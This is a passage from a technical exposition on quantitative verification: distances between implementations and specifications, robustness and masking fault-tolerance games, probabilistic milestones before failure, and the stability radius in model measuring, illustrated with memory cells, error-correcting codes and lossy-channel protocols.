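- The implementation outputs one b and then a forever.
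- The design outputs only a.
- The specification allows a forever, but a b leads to a state that allows only c.

The implementation differs from the design in one letter, so its limit-average distance from the design is 0. The design obeys the specification, so its distance from the specification is also 0. But the b forces Player 2 into the state that allows only c, where every later a counts as an error of 1, so the distance from the implementation to the specification is 1.

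### Limit average, discounted sum, maximum and total

After assigning a number to each round's error, we must also choose how to combine the infinite list of numbers into one. Consider two more devices under S1 and the standard error model. The first outputs b, b, b and then a forever, so it makes one early error. The second outputs a thousand a's and then b forever, so it works well for a long time and then breaks down permanently.

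| Rule | Question it answers | One early error | Late breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit average | How often do errors occur in the long run? | 0 | 1/3 |
| Discounted sum, λ = 0.9 | How much goes wrong soon? | 0.081 | below 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| Maximum | How bad is the worst single error? | 1 | 1 |
| Total | How much goes wrong altogether? | 1 | infinite |

The limit average and the discounted sum rank the two devices in opposite orders. The limit average suits a server that its operators can restart after an early fault. The discounted sum suits a system that will probably be out of service before step 1,000, and λ should reflect the system's expected lifetime. If a system has a 10 per cent chance of being taken out of service after each step, it is still running at step i with probability 0.9ⁱ, which is the weight λ = 0.9 gives to an error at that step.

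The total is the natural choice for finite runs. For two finite traces of equal length, it is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ. On infinite traces, the total is infinite for any device that keeps making errors, so it cannot distinguish between I3, I4 and I5. Fahrenberg and colleagues present the limit average and discounting as two ways to get a finite value.

The maximum is useful only if errors differ in size. If every error counts as 1, the maximum is 1 for every device that ever errs. At a railway crossing, where an error is measured by how many seconds late the gates close, the maximum is often the best choice. Gates that are 59 seconds late once and then always on time have a maximum of 59 and a limit average of 0, while gates that are always 2 seconds late score 2 on both. The limit average therefore ranks the first gates as better, even though they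 nearly caused a collision.

Fahrenberg and colleagues list two further rules. The Cantor distance is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of letters that match before the first mismatch. It ignores everything after that mismatch, so it gives 1/3 for the device with one early error and 1/1003 for the one that breaks down late. The maximum-lead distance, for numeric labels, is the largest gap between the running totals of the two traces. It is useful when small delays accumulate.

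### Timing errors

Delays that accumulate are the subject of Chatterjee and Prabhu (2012), in *Quantitative Timed Simulation Functions and Refinement Metrics for Timed Systems*. They compare timed automata, which are transition systems with clocks, and measure when each event happens from the start of the run. If the two systems produce different events, the distance is infinite. Otherwise, let gₙ be the gap between the times at which they make their n-th transition. Chatterjee and Prabhu define three distances from these gaps:

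- The largest discrepancy is the supremum of gₙ over all n.
- The eventual discrepancy is the limit, as M grows, of the supremum of gₙ over n ≥ M. It ignores gaps that occur only during start-up.
- The average discrepancy is the long-run average of gₙ per transition (the upper limit, if the average does not settle).

Their examples show how the three differ. In the first, the implementation can delay its first transition until time 10, while the specification must make its first transition by time 1. The specification then waits, and the two systems stay in step after that. In the second, the same gap of 9 recurs once in every cycle of three transitions. In the third, one system makes its n-th transition at time n and the other at time 2n.

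| Timing of the two systems | Largest | Eventual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 9 at the start only | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap of 9 at every third transition | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Gap of n at the n-th transition | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The last row shows why the starting point for measuring time matters. Each step of the slower system takes one time unit longer than it should, so comparing step lengths gives a distance of 1. Comparing total time since the start of the run gives an infinite distance, because the delays add up without limit. Only the infinite distance reflects the problem for two machines that must meet at fixed times.

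Timed models can also contain Zeno runs, in which infinitely many transitions happen within a finite time. No physical system can produce these runs, and Chatterjee and Prabhu exclude them from the implementation. In the first example, this changes the eventual discrepancy from 9 to 0. Without the exclusion, the implementation could loop after its first transition while its clock stood still, and the two systems would never get back in step.

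Chatterjee and Prabhu recommend looking at all three distances, because a change that lowers one can raise another. For instance, a controller that corrects a large initial delay by running slightly late in every later cycle lowers the largest discrepancy but raises the average.

### Requirements that something must keep happening

The rule about b's is a safety requirement because it forbids something, and a finite stretch of output can prove a violation. A liveness requirement says that something must eventually happen, such as a reply to every request. No finite stretch of output can prove a violation of it, because the reply may still come.

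Černý and colleagues express liveness through fairness conditions. A Büchi condition, or weak fairness, requires a run to visit a given set of states infinitely often. A Streett condition, or strong fairness, consists of pairs of sets and requires, for each pair, that a run that visits the first set infinitely often also visit the second infinitely often. In the game, if Player 1's run is fair and Player 2's is not, the play receives the highest possible value, however few labels mismatch.

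In their example, the specification has a middle state and two loops of two steps each. The specification mismatches one of the implementation's two letters on the left loop, for an average error of 1/2, and both letters on the right loop, for an average error of 1. The fairness condition requires Player 2 to take the right loop infinitely often.

A player with a finite memory of size m can count m loops, take the left one m − 1 times, and then take the right one once. The average is

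((m − 1) · 1/2 + 1) / m = 1/2 + 1/(2m),

which is 0.55 for m = 10 and 0.505 for m = 100. To reach 1/2, Player 2 has to make the right loop ever rarer, for example by taking one left loop before the first visit, two before the second, three before the third, and so on. The share of right loops then tends to 0, though their number is infinite. No finite memory can keep such a count, so the distance is 1/2 but no finite-state strategy attains it.

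This distance does not measure waiting times, because the strategy that attains 1/2 satisfies the fairness condition at longer and longer intervals and the limit average does not penalize the wait. If replies must come within ten steps, the specification should include that bound as a safety requirement, or the error model should add a penalty for each step of delay.

Černý and colleagues do not combine fairness with discounting, because a discounted sum depends almost entirely on the beginning of a run, while fairness depends only on the infinite remainder. Suppose the right loop had no way back. Under the limit average, fairness would force Player 2 to enter it eventually and stay there, and the distance would rise from 1/2 to 1. Under discounting, Player 2 could stay on the left for N steps before crossing over, and the extra distance would shrink towards 0 as N grew, so the discounted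 distance would be the same as without the fairness condition.

Fairness also affects how long the distances take to compute. They can still be computed in polynomial time with Büchi conditions, but the algorithm that Černý and colleagues use for Streett conditions takes exponential time.

### Checking the choice before using it

An engineer can test an error model and an accumulation rule on small systems whose order everyone agrees on. The devices with runs of three, four and five b's are a good test because they differ only in how long each violation lasts. Output modification fails this test. Other useful pairs differ only in how often an error occurs, how early it comes or how serious it is. If the computed order contradicts the agreed one, the engineer can usually find the reason in Player 2's optimal strategy. For I5, the reason is the jump from state 2 back to state 0.

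The other check is to vary the penalties and see where the ranking changes, which is just as necessary when the systems are learned policies. For I4 and I5, suppose Player 2 can cheat either by following an existing edge under a false label, with penalty c, or by staying put for a round, with penalty 1. I4 requires one cheat per cycle, so its distance is the smaller of c and 1, divided by 4. I5 requires either one false label or two rounds of staying put per cycle, so its distance is the smaller of c and 2, divided by 5. I5 has the smaller distance when c is below 1.25, and I4 does when c is above it. An engineer who cannot say whether c should be 1.2 or 1.3 therefore cannot use this distance to rank the two devices.

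## Measuring how many faults a correct implementation tolerates

A different error model or accumulation rule can change how incorrect systems rank, but a correct implementation always has a correctness distance of 0 because Player 2 never has to cheat against it. I1 (which outputs only a), I2 (which never outputs two b's in a row) and S1 itself are therefore all at distance 0 from S1, even though they differ in how many faults it takes to produce a third b.

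Two distances measure this difference. The robustness distance of Černý and colleagues is the share of steps at which errors have to be ruled out because they would be fatal. The masking distance depends on how many faults it takes to cause a failure visible to the user.

### The robustness game

In the robustness game, an error means that the implementation follows one of its own transitions but outputs a different letter. Each round has three steps:

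1. Player 2, who moves in the specification, permits or forbids an error in this round.
2. Player 1 moves in the implementation. If Player 2 has permitted an error, Player 1 may take either an ordinary transition or an erroneous one.
3. Player 2 matches the letter with a transition of the specification, and this time cannot cheat.

Forbidding an error has a cost and permitting one is free. The robustness distance is the share of rounds in which Player 2 has to forbid errors to avoid getting stuck, so a lower value is better. (In the formal game a round takes four moves, because Player 1 has to copy the decision to permit or forbid into the other system. Forbidding has weight 2 in both systems, so the average over all moves again equals the share of rounds.)

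Against I1, Player 2 permits an error in states 0 and 1 of S1 and forbids it in state 2. If Player 1 errs at every opportunity, the output is b, b, a repeated forever, and Player 2 forbids an error in one round out of three. The distance is 1/3.

I2 has less room for error because it outputs some b's of its own. Player 1's best play against it is this:

| Round | Player 2's decision | Player 1's move in I2 | Output |
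|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permit | Error: stays in state 0, as if it had output a | b |
| 2 | Forbid | Ordinary move from state 0 to state 1 | b |
| 3 | Forbid | Ordinary move from state 1 to state 0 | a |

Player 2 has to forbid the error in round 2, because a second b that left I2 in state 0 would allow a third b without another error. Player 2 also has to forbid the error in round 3, where it would itself be the third b. The distance is therefore 2/3.

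S1, used as an implementation of itself, tolerates no errors. A single error at any point can output a b and return the implementation to state 0, from which it may output two more b's without error. Player 2 therefore has to forbid errors in every round, so the distance is 1.

| Implementation | Coverage distance | Robustness distance |
|---|---|---|
| I1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| I2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| S1 | 0 | 1 |

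In this example, a device that uses more of the permitted behaviour tolerates less error. An engineer who minimises only the robustness distance will therefore tend to choose the implementation that uses the least of that behaviour.

The value 1/3 assumes that player 2, who knows how many b's have just appeared, forbids an error exactly when it would make I1 fail. Random faults can occur at any moment, so 1/3 should not be read as an error rate, and I1 fails if two thirds of its letters go wrong at random. Even if each letter of I1 independently turns into a b with probability only 0.1, the first run of three b's is complete after 1,110 letters on average.

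### Error-correcting codes

Černý and colleagues tested the robustness distance on three ways of sending data over a noisy channel, where the only errors are flipped bits. The first has no error correction. The second, the Hamming(7,4) code, adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can repair any single flip among the seven. The third, triple modular redundancy, sends every bit three times and takes a majority vote, so it can repair one flip among the three copies. The specification is an ideal system that tolerates any number of flips.

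The distances were 1, 6/7 and 2/3. Each equals 1 minus the fraction of flips that the code can repair. In a Hamming block, for example, Player 1 uses the first permitted error at once, and Player 2 must forbid errors in the other six bits.

The distance does not account for how much data each code sends. The table adds this, along with the chance that four bits of data arrive damaged if each transmitted bit flips independently with probability 0.01.

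| Code | Robustness distance | Bits sent per four bits of data | Chance of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Hamming(7,4) | 6/7 | 7 | 0.20% |
| Triple redundancy | 2/3 | 12 | 0.12% |

In practice, the Hamming code removes about 95 per cent of the damage, and triple redundancy uses 12 bits instead of 7 to do slightly better. Yet the robustness distance places the Hamming code closer to no correction than to triple redundancy. Sending each bit five times would lower the distance to 3/5, and further repetition would bring it closer to 1/2 while the rate of useful data fell towards zero. The robustness distance is therefore best used to compare codes with the same data rate.

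### Two limits of the robustness distance

The first limit is that every incorrect implementation scores 1, because Player 2 cannot cheat and eventually gets stuck. Even a device that outputs *b* three times and then *a* forever scores 1, although its limit-average correctness distance is 0.

A score of 1 can therefore mean that the implementation is incorrect, or that it is correct but tolerates no faults. The yes-or-no simulation check distinguishes these cases, so an engineer should run it first.

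The second limit is that a system's robustness distance from itself can be anything from 0 to 1. Consider a system that may output a or b at every odd step but only a at every even step. It tolerates errors only at odd steps, so its distance from itself is 1/2. Černý and colleagues note that for every rational number between 0 and 1, there is a system at that distance from itself. The robustness distance describes how much room the specification leaves for errors in the implementation, so a high value does not mean that the two systems behave differently.

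### Faults that the modeller injects

Errors in the robustness game change only the letter on a transition, never its destination. Many real faults instead put the system in a different state. When a bit in a computer's memory flips, for instance, nothing may be visible at first, but the memory is now in a state that it could not have reached by itself. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* lets the modeller add such faults to the implementation as extra transitions with their own labels. These transitions may lead anywhere, including to states that the fault-free system doesn't have.

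The specification in this approach is the nominal model, which describes how the system behaves when nothing goes wrong. A fault is masked if users cannot notice that it happened. Formally, a masking simulation is a relation M between the states of the nominal model and those of the implementation. It contains the pair of initial states, and three conditions hold whenever it contains (s, s′):

- The implementation can match every move of the nominal model from s, and M contains the resulting pair.
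- The nominal model can match every ordinary move of the implementation from s′, and M contains the resulting pair.
- If a fault takes the implementation from s′ to t′, the nominal model stays where it is, and M contains (s, t′).

The first two conditions amount to bisimulation, so an implementation must be able to do everything the nominal model can do. A loose specification is therefore unsuitable as a nominal model. For example, I1 satisfies S1 and has the best robustness distance of the three devices above. But its masking distance from S1 is 1, the worst possible, because S1 can output a b and I1 cannot.

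The corresponding game has two players called the Refuter and the Verifier. The Refuter may move in either system or trigger a fault. The Verifier has to match an ordinary move in the other system, and answers a fault with a masking move that leaves the nominal model unchanged. If the Verifier has no answer, the play reaches an error state. The payoff is

1 / (1 + k),

where k is the number of faults before the error state, or 0 if the play never gets there. The Refuter wants a large payoff and so looks for the failure that needs the fewest faults, while the Verifier tries to make the Refuter use as many as possible. The masking distance d(I, N) of an implementation I from its nominal model N is the value of this game. (The original paper writes the nominal model first.)

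| Masking distance | Meaning in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | The systems differ even without faults |
| 1/2 | The first fault causes a failure |
| 1/3 | The system masks one fault, and the second causes a failure |
| 1/4 | The system masks two faults, and the third causes a failure |
| 0 | The system masks every fault in the model |

Each additional masked fault lowers the distance by less than the one before. One more lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3 in a weak system but only from 1/10 to 1/11 in a strong one, so it is safer to convert distances back to numbers of faults before comparing or averaging them.

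The same unevenness weakens the triangle inequality. *Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* proves the inequality for successive versions of a system in which each version keeps the earlier faults and may add new ones, and recommends it for estimating the total distance after several rounds of development. If each of two rounds has a distance of 1/3, the total is at most 2/3. The largest possible distance below 2/3 is 1/2, so the bound guarantees only that the final system works when there are no faults.

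### The three-bit memory cell

The paper's main example is a memory cell that stores one bit. A user can write a 0 or a 1 to the nominal cell and read back the last value written. The fault-tolerant version stores three copies of the bit, writes to all three at once, and returns the majority value when read. A fault flips one of the copies.

To compute the distance, the algorithm searches backwards from the error state and finds how many faults the Refuter still needs from each position. The number is 0 at the error state. In a position where the Refuter moves, it is the smallest number among the possible next positions, and where the Verifier moves, it is the largest. Every fault along the way adds 1. If the user last wrote a 0, the positions that matter are these:

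| Copies flipped | Refuter's best move | Faults still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Read a 1, which the nominal cell cannot match | 0 |
| One | Flip a second copy | 1 |
| None | Flip a first copy | 2 |

Two faults are needed from the start, so the distance is 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

*Measuring Masking Fault-Tolerance* interprets this value inconsistently. It says the cell can mask only one fault when it introduces the example, but two when it discusses the experiments. The correct number is one. The confusion probably arises because the Verifier answers the second flip with a masking move, and the play reaches the error state only at the next read. By then the majority is wrong, so the second fault has not been masked. A write before that read would repair all three copies, but the Refuter never allows one.

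The masking distance also depends on which faults the modeller includes. If the model allows only one flip in total, the same cell has a masking distance of 0, since it masks every fault that can occur. If the modeller adds a fault that flips two copies at once, the distance rises to 1/2. Masking distances are therefore comparable only between systems with the same list of faults.

### Results from MaskD

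The researchers built a tool called MaskD that computes the masking distance from a nominal model and a fault-tolerant one. They ran it on a laptop with a 1.3 GHz processor and 4 GB of memory. For memory cells with more copies the results were:

| Copies | Flips that cause a failure | Masking distance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.7 s |
| 5 | 3 | 1/4 | 1.5 s |
| 7 | 4 | 1/5 | 27 s |
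| 9 | 5 | 1/6 | 34 min 33 s |

The backward search takes time proportional to the size of the game graph, a much better bound than the one for the correctness and robustness distances. But the graph grows quickly, since n copies have 2ⁿ combinations of values. Going from seven copies to nine made the calculation about 77 times slower.

The largest case study was the Bounded Retransmission Protocol, which sends a file in chunks and resends a lost chunk a limited number of times. Its sender and receiver take many internal steps that a user doesn't see, which an exact step-by-step comparison would count as differences. The researchers therefore used a weak version of the distance, in which a player may take any number of internal steps before and after a visible one.

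| Retransmissions allowed | Masking distance | Time, 1 chunk | Time, 3 chunks | Time, 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1.2 s | 5.5 s | 6.7 s |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1.4 s | 14.9 s | 32 s |
| 5 | 1/7 | 1.5 s | 1 min 28 s | 1 min 51 s |
| 7 | 1/9 | 2.1 s | 4 min 40 s | 6 min 35 s |

With r retransmissions, the distance is 1/(r + 2), because the protocol masks r losses and fails at the next one. The number of chunks does not affect the distance, since in the worst case all the losses hit the same chunk.

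In the Byzantine generals problem, loyal generals must agree on a plan even though other generals may be traitors who send false messages. A fault turns a loyal general into a traitor. MaskD computed a distance of 1/2 for three generals and 1/3 for four, which agrees with the classic result that tolerating one traitor takes at least four generals.

In the dining philosophers problem, neighbours at a round table share forks and each needs two to eat. One philosopher picks up the left fork first and the others pick up the right fork first, which prevents a deadlock where everyone holds one fork and waits. A fault makes one of the others start with the left fork. With n philosophers, for n from two to five, the distance was 1/n, so deadlock occurs only if all n − 1 of them switch.

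### Faults with probabilities

The masking distance depends on the number of faults but not on how likely they are. Suppose the retransmission protocol allows three retransmissions and each message is lost with probability 0.1. Each chunk fails with probability 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. A file of five chunks is about five times as likely to fail as a file of one, although both have a masking distance of 1/5.

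*A Stochastic Game Approach to Masking Fault-Tolerance* (Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues, 2022) extended the game to systems with probabilistic faults. Its memory cell has a tick action that marks one unit of time. In the nominal cell, a tick starts a refresh with probability p and otherwise does nothing. The fault-tolerant cell adds a third outcome, in which the tick makes a fault possible, with probability q. A refresh reads the majority value and writes it back to every copy, which repairs any earlier flip.

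When the Refuter plays a tick, the Verifier has to choose a coupling, which is a way of pairing the random outcomes of the two systems. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the best coupling has both cells refresh together with probability 0.05. With probability 0.1 a fault becomes possible in the fault-tolerant cell while the nominal cell does nothing, and with probability 0.85 nothing happens in either. If the Verifier paired a refresh in one cell with no event in the other, the Refuter could play the refresh and the Verifier could not match it. There are infinitely many couplings, but a finite set of linear equations describes them all, so an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether an implementation masks every fault.

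Most real systems eventually fail, however, and for these the researchers compute the expected number of milestones before failure. A milestone is any event the modeller chooses to count, such as a tick, a masked fault or a delivered message. The Verifier now tries to maximize this number and the Refuter tries to minimize it. Unlike the robustness and masking distances, this number is better when it is higher, and it has no upper limit.

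The expected number makes sense only if the system fails with probability 1, since otherwise the total could be infinite. The Refuter must also play fairly, which means that any move available infinitely often must occur infinitely often. Without fairness, the Refuter could read the memory forever. If ticks are the milestones, a memory that never failed would then get 0, the worst possible score. An algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a system fails with probability 1 under fair play.

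The 2022 result covers only strategies that depend on the current position. Castro, D'Argenio and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Masking Fault-Tolerance via Fair Stochastic Games*, removed this restriction and allowed milestones to have different weights. They also explain why they did not use the existing distances for probabilistic systems. Without discounting, those distances are always 1 for a system that is certain to fail, no matter when it fails. Discounted versions distinguish early failures from late ones, but they give only a relative score and cannot count particular events. Engineers often use the mean time to failure instead, which is similar to counting ticks, but calculating it normally requires listing the failure states by hand. In the masking game, the failure states follow from the comparison with the nominal model.

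Putruele, Demasi and colleagues (2024), in *Tolerange*, describe a tool that carries out these calculations. With a fault probability of 0.05 per tick, the expected number of ticks before a memory cell fails is as follows (rounded to whole ticks):

| Copies | Refresh probability 0.05 | Refresh probability 0.1 | Refresh probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 240 |
| 5 | 140 | 260 | 2,660 |
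| 7 | 300 | 800 | 29,281 |

The first row can be checked by hand. Let E₀ be the expected number of ticks when all three copies are right, and E₁ the number when one is wrong. The first fault takes 1/q ticks on average, so E₀ = 1/q + E₁. After that, each tick may bring a refresh, a fatal second fault, or neither:

E₁ = 1 + p·E₀ + (1 − p − q)·E₁

Solving the two equations gives E₀ = 2/q + p/q². For q = 0.05 and p = 0.5 this is 40 + 200 = 240, as in the table. The first term is the time until two faults have occurred, and the second is the time gained by refreshing. (Writes also repair the cell, but the Refuter can make them as rare as it likes without breaking the fairness rule.)

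These numbers help a designer choose between adding copies to the memory, which takes more hardware, and refreshing it more often, which takes more time. The masking distance cannot settle this choice because it always ranks five copies above three. Yet three copies with a refresh probability of 0.5 last 240 ticks, while five copies with a refresh probability of 0.05 last only 140.

However, the choice of milestone can reverse a ranking. A cell with five copies and a refresh probability of 0.1 lasts 260 ticks, slightly longer than the 240 ticks of a cell with three copies and a refresh probability of 0.5. If refreshes are the milestones instead, the five-copy cell scores 26 and the three-copy cell scores 120. A refresh only helps keep the memory correct, so counting refreshes gives a higher score to a cell that needs more of them. A milestone should be something the system's user values.

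Castro and colleagues also studied a design in which three processors send their results to a memory through three voters, and either kind of component can fail. They kept the total fault probability at 0.1 per tick and changed how it was divided:

| Processor faults | Voter faults | Expected ticks before failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 21.8 |
| 0.07 | 0.03 | 24.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 25 |

The design lasts longest when faults are split evenly between processors and voters. The figures are consistent with two faults being fatal if they hit the same kind of component, but not if they hit one processor and one voter. With an even split, the second fault is fatal half the time. The masking distance would be 1/3 in all three cases, since two processor faults are always possible.

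Small probabilities make the calculation slow. The game for the seven-copy memory has only 1,009 states, but with a refresh probability of 0.5, counting refreshes took about five minutes when the fault probability was 0.5 and almost twelve hours when it was 0.05. Putruele and colleagues attribute this to the linear programs the tool solves at each step, and report that small probabilities often affect the running time more than the model's size does. Faults in real hardware are usually much rarer than one in twenty ticks, so the tool has the most difficulty with the systems engineers most want to measure.

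## Computing the largest perturbation that leaves a specification satisfied

The robustness and masking distances each use a game designed for particular kinds of fault, but model measuring is more general. The user defines the distance from the system's model to every other model, and an algorithm computes how far a model can be from the system's before the verdict on the specification changes. *From Model Checking to Model Measuring* (Henzinger and Otop, 2013) defined this problem and solved it for a large class of distances. Alur and colleagues had earlier used the term "model measuring" for a related problem, in which the system stays fixed and the formula contains an adjustable bound.

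### The stability radius

Let M be the model of the system and P the specification. A similarity measure d_M gives every model M′ its distance from M, with d_M(M) = 0. If M satisfies P, the stability radius is

radius = sup { ρ ≥ 0 : every model M′ with d_M(M′) < ρ satisfies P }.

If every run of M violates P, the same definition applies with "violates P on every run" in place of "satisfies P". If some runs of M satisfy P and others violate it, the radius is 0.

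The device I1 outputs only a, so it satisfies the rule against more than two b's in a row. If the distance counts changed letters, breaking the rule takes changes to three neighbouring letters, so I1's radius is 3. The device I3 outputs only b and violates the rule. If the distance is the long-run share of changed letters, I3's radius is 1/3, the same as its correctness distance, because both are the smallest share of letters that must change to correct its only run.

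Henzinger and Otop also rescale the radius to a measure between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 2^(−radius − 1) for a satisfied specification and 2^(−radius − 1) for a violated one:

| Radius | Measure if M satisfies P | Measure if M violates P |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |
| infinite | 1 | 0 |

The measure puts satisfied and violated specifications on one scale, but it barely distinguishes between large radii. Raising the radius from 10 to 20 increases the measure by less than 0.0005, so the radius itself is easier to interpret.

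Henzinger and Otop state that the measure of "P and Q" is the smaller of the two separate measures. This is true when M satisfies both, since the nearest violation of either one also violates the conjunction, but it can fail otherwise. For example, if P has measure 0.9375, then "not P" has measure 0.0625, but "P and not P" has measure 0 because no model satisfies it.

### Finding the cheapest violation

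Ordinary model checking builds one automaton that accepts the traces of M and another that accepts every trace violating P. It then combines the two and looks for a trace that both accept. Model measuring changes only the first automaton:

1. Build a weighted automaton that assigns a cost to each trace. The traces of M cost 0, and traces that deviate from M cost more.
2. Build a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the traces that violate P.
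3. Form the product, which runs both automata on the same trace and takes its weights from the first.
4. Find the lowest cost of any accepted run.

The distance d_M(M′) is the highest cost of any trace of M′. A trace's cost may be the total, maximum, discounted sum or limit average of the costs along it, as described earlier.

The result of step 4 is the stability radius. Suppose the cheapest violation costs c. A model whose only trace is this violation lies at distance c from M and breaks P, so the radius is at most c. Now take any model closer to M than c. All its traces cost less than c, so none of them is a violation and the model satisfies P. The radius is therefore at least c. (If no violation is cheapest, because the costs only approach c, the argument works with violations that cost slightly more than c.)

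When M violates P on every run, the second automaton accepts the traces that satisfy P instead, and the algorithm finds the cheapest correction.

### A protocol over a channel that loses packets

Consider a sender that has to get one packet to a receiver. They share a variable, the channel, which is either empty or full. The protocol takes one of these steps at a time:

- If the channel is full, the receiver takes the packet and empties it (letter: receive).
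- If the channel is empty and the packet has not arrived, the sender puts the packet into the channel (letter: send). It does this at most three times.
- If three attempts have failed, the sender gives up (letter: quit).
- After a receive or a quit, nothing more happens (letter: idle).

Over a reliable channel, the only trace is send, receive and then idle forever. The specification requires that the receiver eventually take the packet.

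To add packet loss to a model, Henzinger and Otop run the unedited model under the control of an external component, which they call a hypervisor. They avoid editing the model because real models are large and edits introduce mistakes. A hypervisor is a small weighted automaton whose states specify which transitions the model may take and what they cost. One state must leave the model unchanged at cost 0, so that the model's own traces have cost 0.

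The hypervisor for packet loss has two states and may switch between them at any step:

- In the normal state, the model takes its usual transition at cost 0.
- In the loss state, the model takes its usual transition, but the channel then returns to its previous value. This costs 1.

If the hypervisor is in the loss state during a send, the sender counts an attempt but the channel stays empty. (In the loss state during a receive, it leaves a duplicate in the channel, which does no harm here.) The violation automaton has a single accepting state with a loop for every letter except receive. The cheapest run of the product is this:

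| Step | Attempts so far | Hypervisor | Letter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Loss | send | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | Loss | send | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Loss | send | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Normal | quit | 0 |
| 5 onwards | 3 | Normal | idle | 0 |

If the hypervisor lets any of the three packets through, the next letter is receive, and the violation automaton rejects the run. The smallest perturbation that causes a violation therefore has size 3, so the stability radius is 3 and the measure is 1 − 2⁻⁴ = 0.9375.

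The radius is 3, but the protocol tolerates only two losses because the definition covers only models strictly closer than the radius. By Henzinger and Otop's definition, the radius for total losses is one more than the number of lost packets the system tolerates, although they describe it as that number. The radius corresponds to the number of faults k in the masking distance 1/(1 + k), which would be 1/4 here.

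A program can find the radius with a shortest-path search. It first marks every state of the product from which an accepted run can continue forever using only transitions of weight zero, such as the state after the sender has given up. The radius is the length of the shortest path from the start to a marked state.

Comparing each faulty trace letter by letter with a trace of the original model looks simpler than using the hypervisor, but it fails for packet loss. After the first loss, the sender is in a state it never reaches over a reliable channel, so no trace of the original model shows what it would do next. An automaton for the comparison would have to contain the whole model.

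Other hypervisors describe other perturbations. For example, if a hypervisor lets an intruder rewrite packets as well as delete them, the radius measures how many forged packets it takes to break the protocol. In principle, the method covers every similarity measure that a weighted automaton can compute, since a hypervisor can run that automaton without using the model.

### Total losses and loss rates

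If the limit average replaces the total, the stability radius becomes a loss rate. This rate is 0 for the three-attempt protocol, because three losses at the start break the specification without affecting the long-run average. The rate is also 0 for any specification that finitely many losses can break, if the system can then run without further losses. This includes every safety requirement that losses can break.

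The loss rate is useful for protocols that retry after a failure. Suppose two computers set up a connection by exchanging three packets in turn, and start again from the first whenever one is lost. No finite number of losses can prevent the connection. To prevent it forever, the channel has to lose at least one packet in every attempt, and it does this at the lowest loss rate by letting two packets through and losing the third.

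| Protocol | Radius for total losses | Radius for loss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after three attempts | 3 | 0 |
| Restarts a three-packet exchange without limit | infinite | 1/3 |

The value 1/3 applies to losses that fall at the worst possible moments. If the channel instead loses each packet at random with probability 1/3, an attempt succeeds with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 per cent, so the computers eventually connect with probability 1.

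Measures based on totals cannot be compared with measures based on rates. A loss rate cannot exceed 1, so a specification that losses can break has a measure between 0.5 and 0.75. The restarting protocol's measure, based on its loss rate, is 0.603, which looks worse than the 0.9375 of the protocol that gives up after three attempts.

### Edit distance

Another similarity measure is the edit distance, the smallest number of edits that turn an output into a trace of the model. An edit deletes, inserts or replaces a letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. Henzinger and Otop build a small hypervisor for each kind of edit and apply the four in succession. For a deletion, the model stays in its current state while the hypervisor reads a letter, which counts as one edit. This is the same move as staying put in the error model that keeps counting.

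For the rule about b's, the radius depends on which edits the engineer includes:

| Model | Insertions and deletions only | All four edits |
|---|---|---|
| I1 (only a) | 3 | 3 |
| I2 (never two b's in a row) | 2 | 1 |
| S1 (never three b's in a row) | 1 | 1 |

I2 can output b, a, b, and replacing the a with a b produces three b's in one edit. Without replacements, the same result takes two edits, such as inserting two b's next to an existing one. I2 is therefore safer than S1 on a channel that only adds or drops letters, but a single error can break either one on a channel that corrupts letters.

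All these distances depend only on what a model outputs. Henzinger and Otop chose this so that two programs for the same algorithm would count as similar even if their code has little in common.

### How hard the radius is to compute

For linear-time specifications, which are conditions on single traces, the algorithm takes polynomial time in the sizes of the two automata. The violation automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula it comes from, but ordinary model checking has the same problem.

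For the limit average and the discounted sum, the algorithm uses linear programming. It remains polynomial even when the weights have many digits, because linear programming has had polynomial algorithms since 1979. Henzinger and Otop treat this as an open question. For the limit average, Karp's method for finding the cycle with the lowest average weight is enough, because there is only one player. The run must also visit accepting states infinitely often, but these visits need not raise the average, as with the fairness conditions discussed earlier.

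A branching-time specification concerns the choices that remain open during a run, for example "from every reachable state, the system can still restart". For these specifications, the algorithm works on the tree of all possible runs and uses automata that read trees instead of traces. It again runs in time polynomial in the sizes of the automata. However, if the cost of a tree is the limit average or discounted sum along its worst path, the problem becomes a two-player game, so polynomial time is guaranteed only for small weights. Henzinger and Otop left open whether a polynomial algorithm exists for such games when the weights have many digits.

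For branching-time specifications, translating the formula into an automaton is the difficult step. Formulas in CTL, a standard branching-time logic, can need exponentially large automata, so computing the radius takes exponential time. By contrast, checking whether a given model satisfies a CTL formula takes only linear time.

No algorithm can avoid this gap. If a similarity measure gives a finite distance to every model of a certain shape, then the measure of a formula is below 1 exactly when some model of that shape violates the formula. Computing the measure therefore determines whether such a model exists, and determining this is known to require exponential time.

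Some natural distances make the problem unsolvable. One example counts swaps of neighbouring letters, where only certain pairs of letters may swap and no other edits are allowed. A program can compute this distance for any single trace in polynomial time, but Henzinger and Otop prove that, for some model and some set of permitted swaps, no algorithm can decide for every linear-time formula whether its measure is 1.

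With swaps alone, a letter may have to pass any number of others, and a finite automaton cannot store them all. The edit distance avoids this problem because a letter that has to move far can be deleted and reinserted, which adds 2 to the distance.

### The robustness distance as a special case

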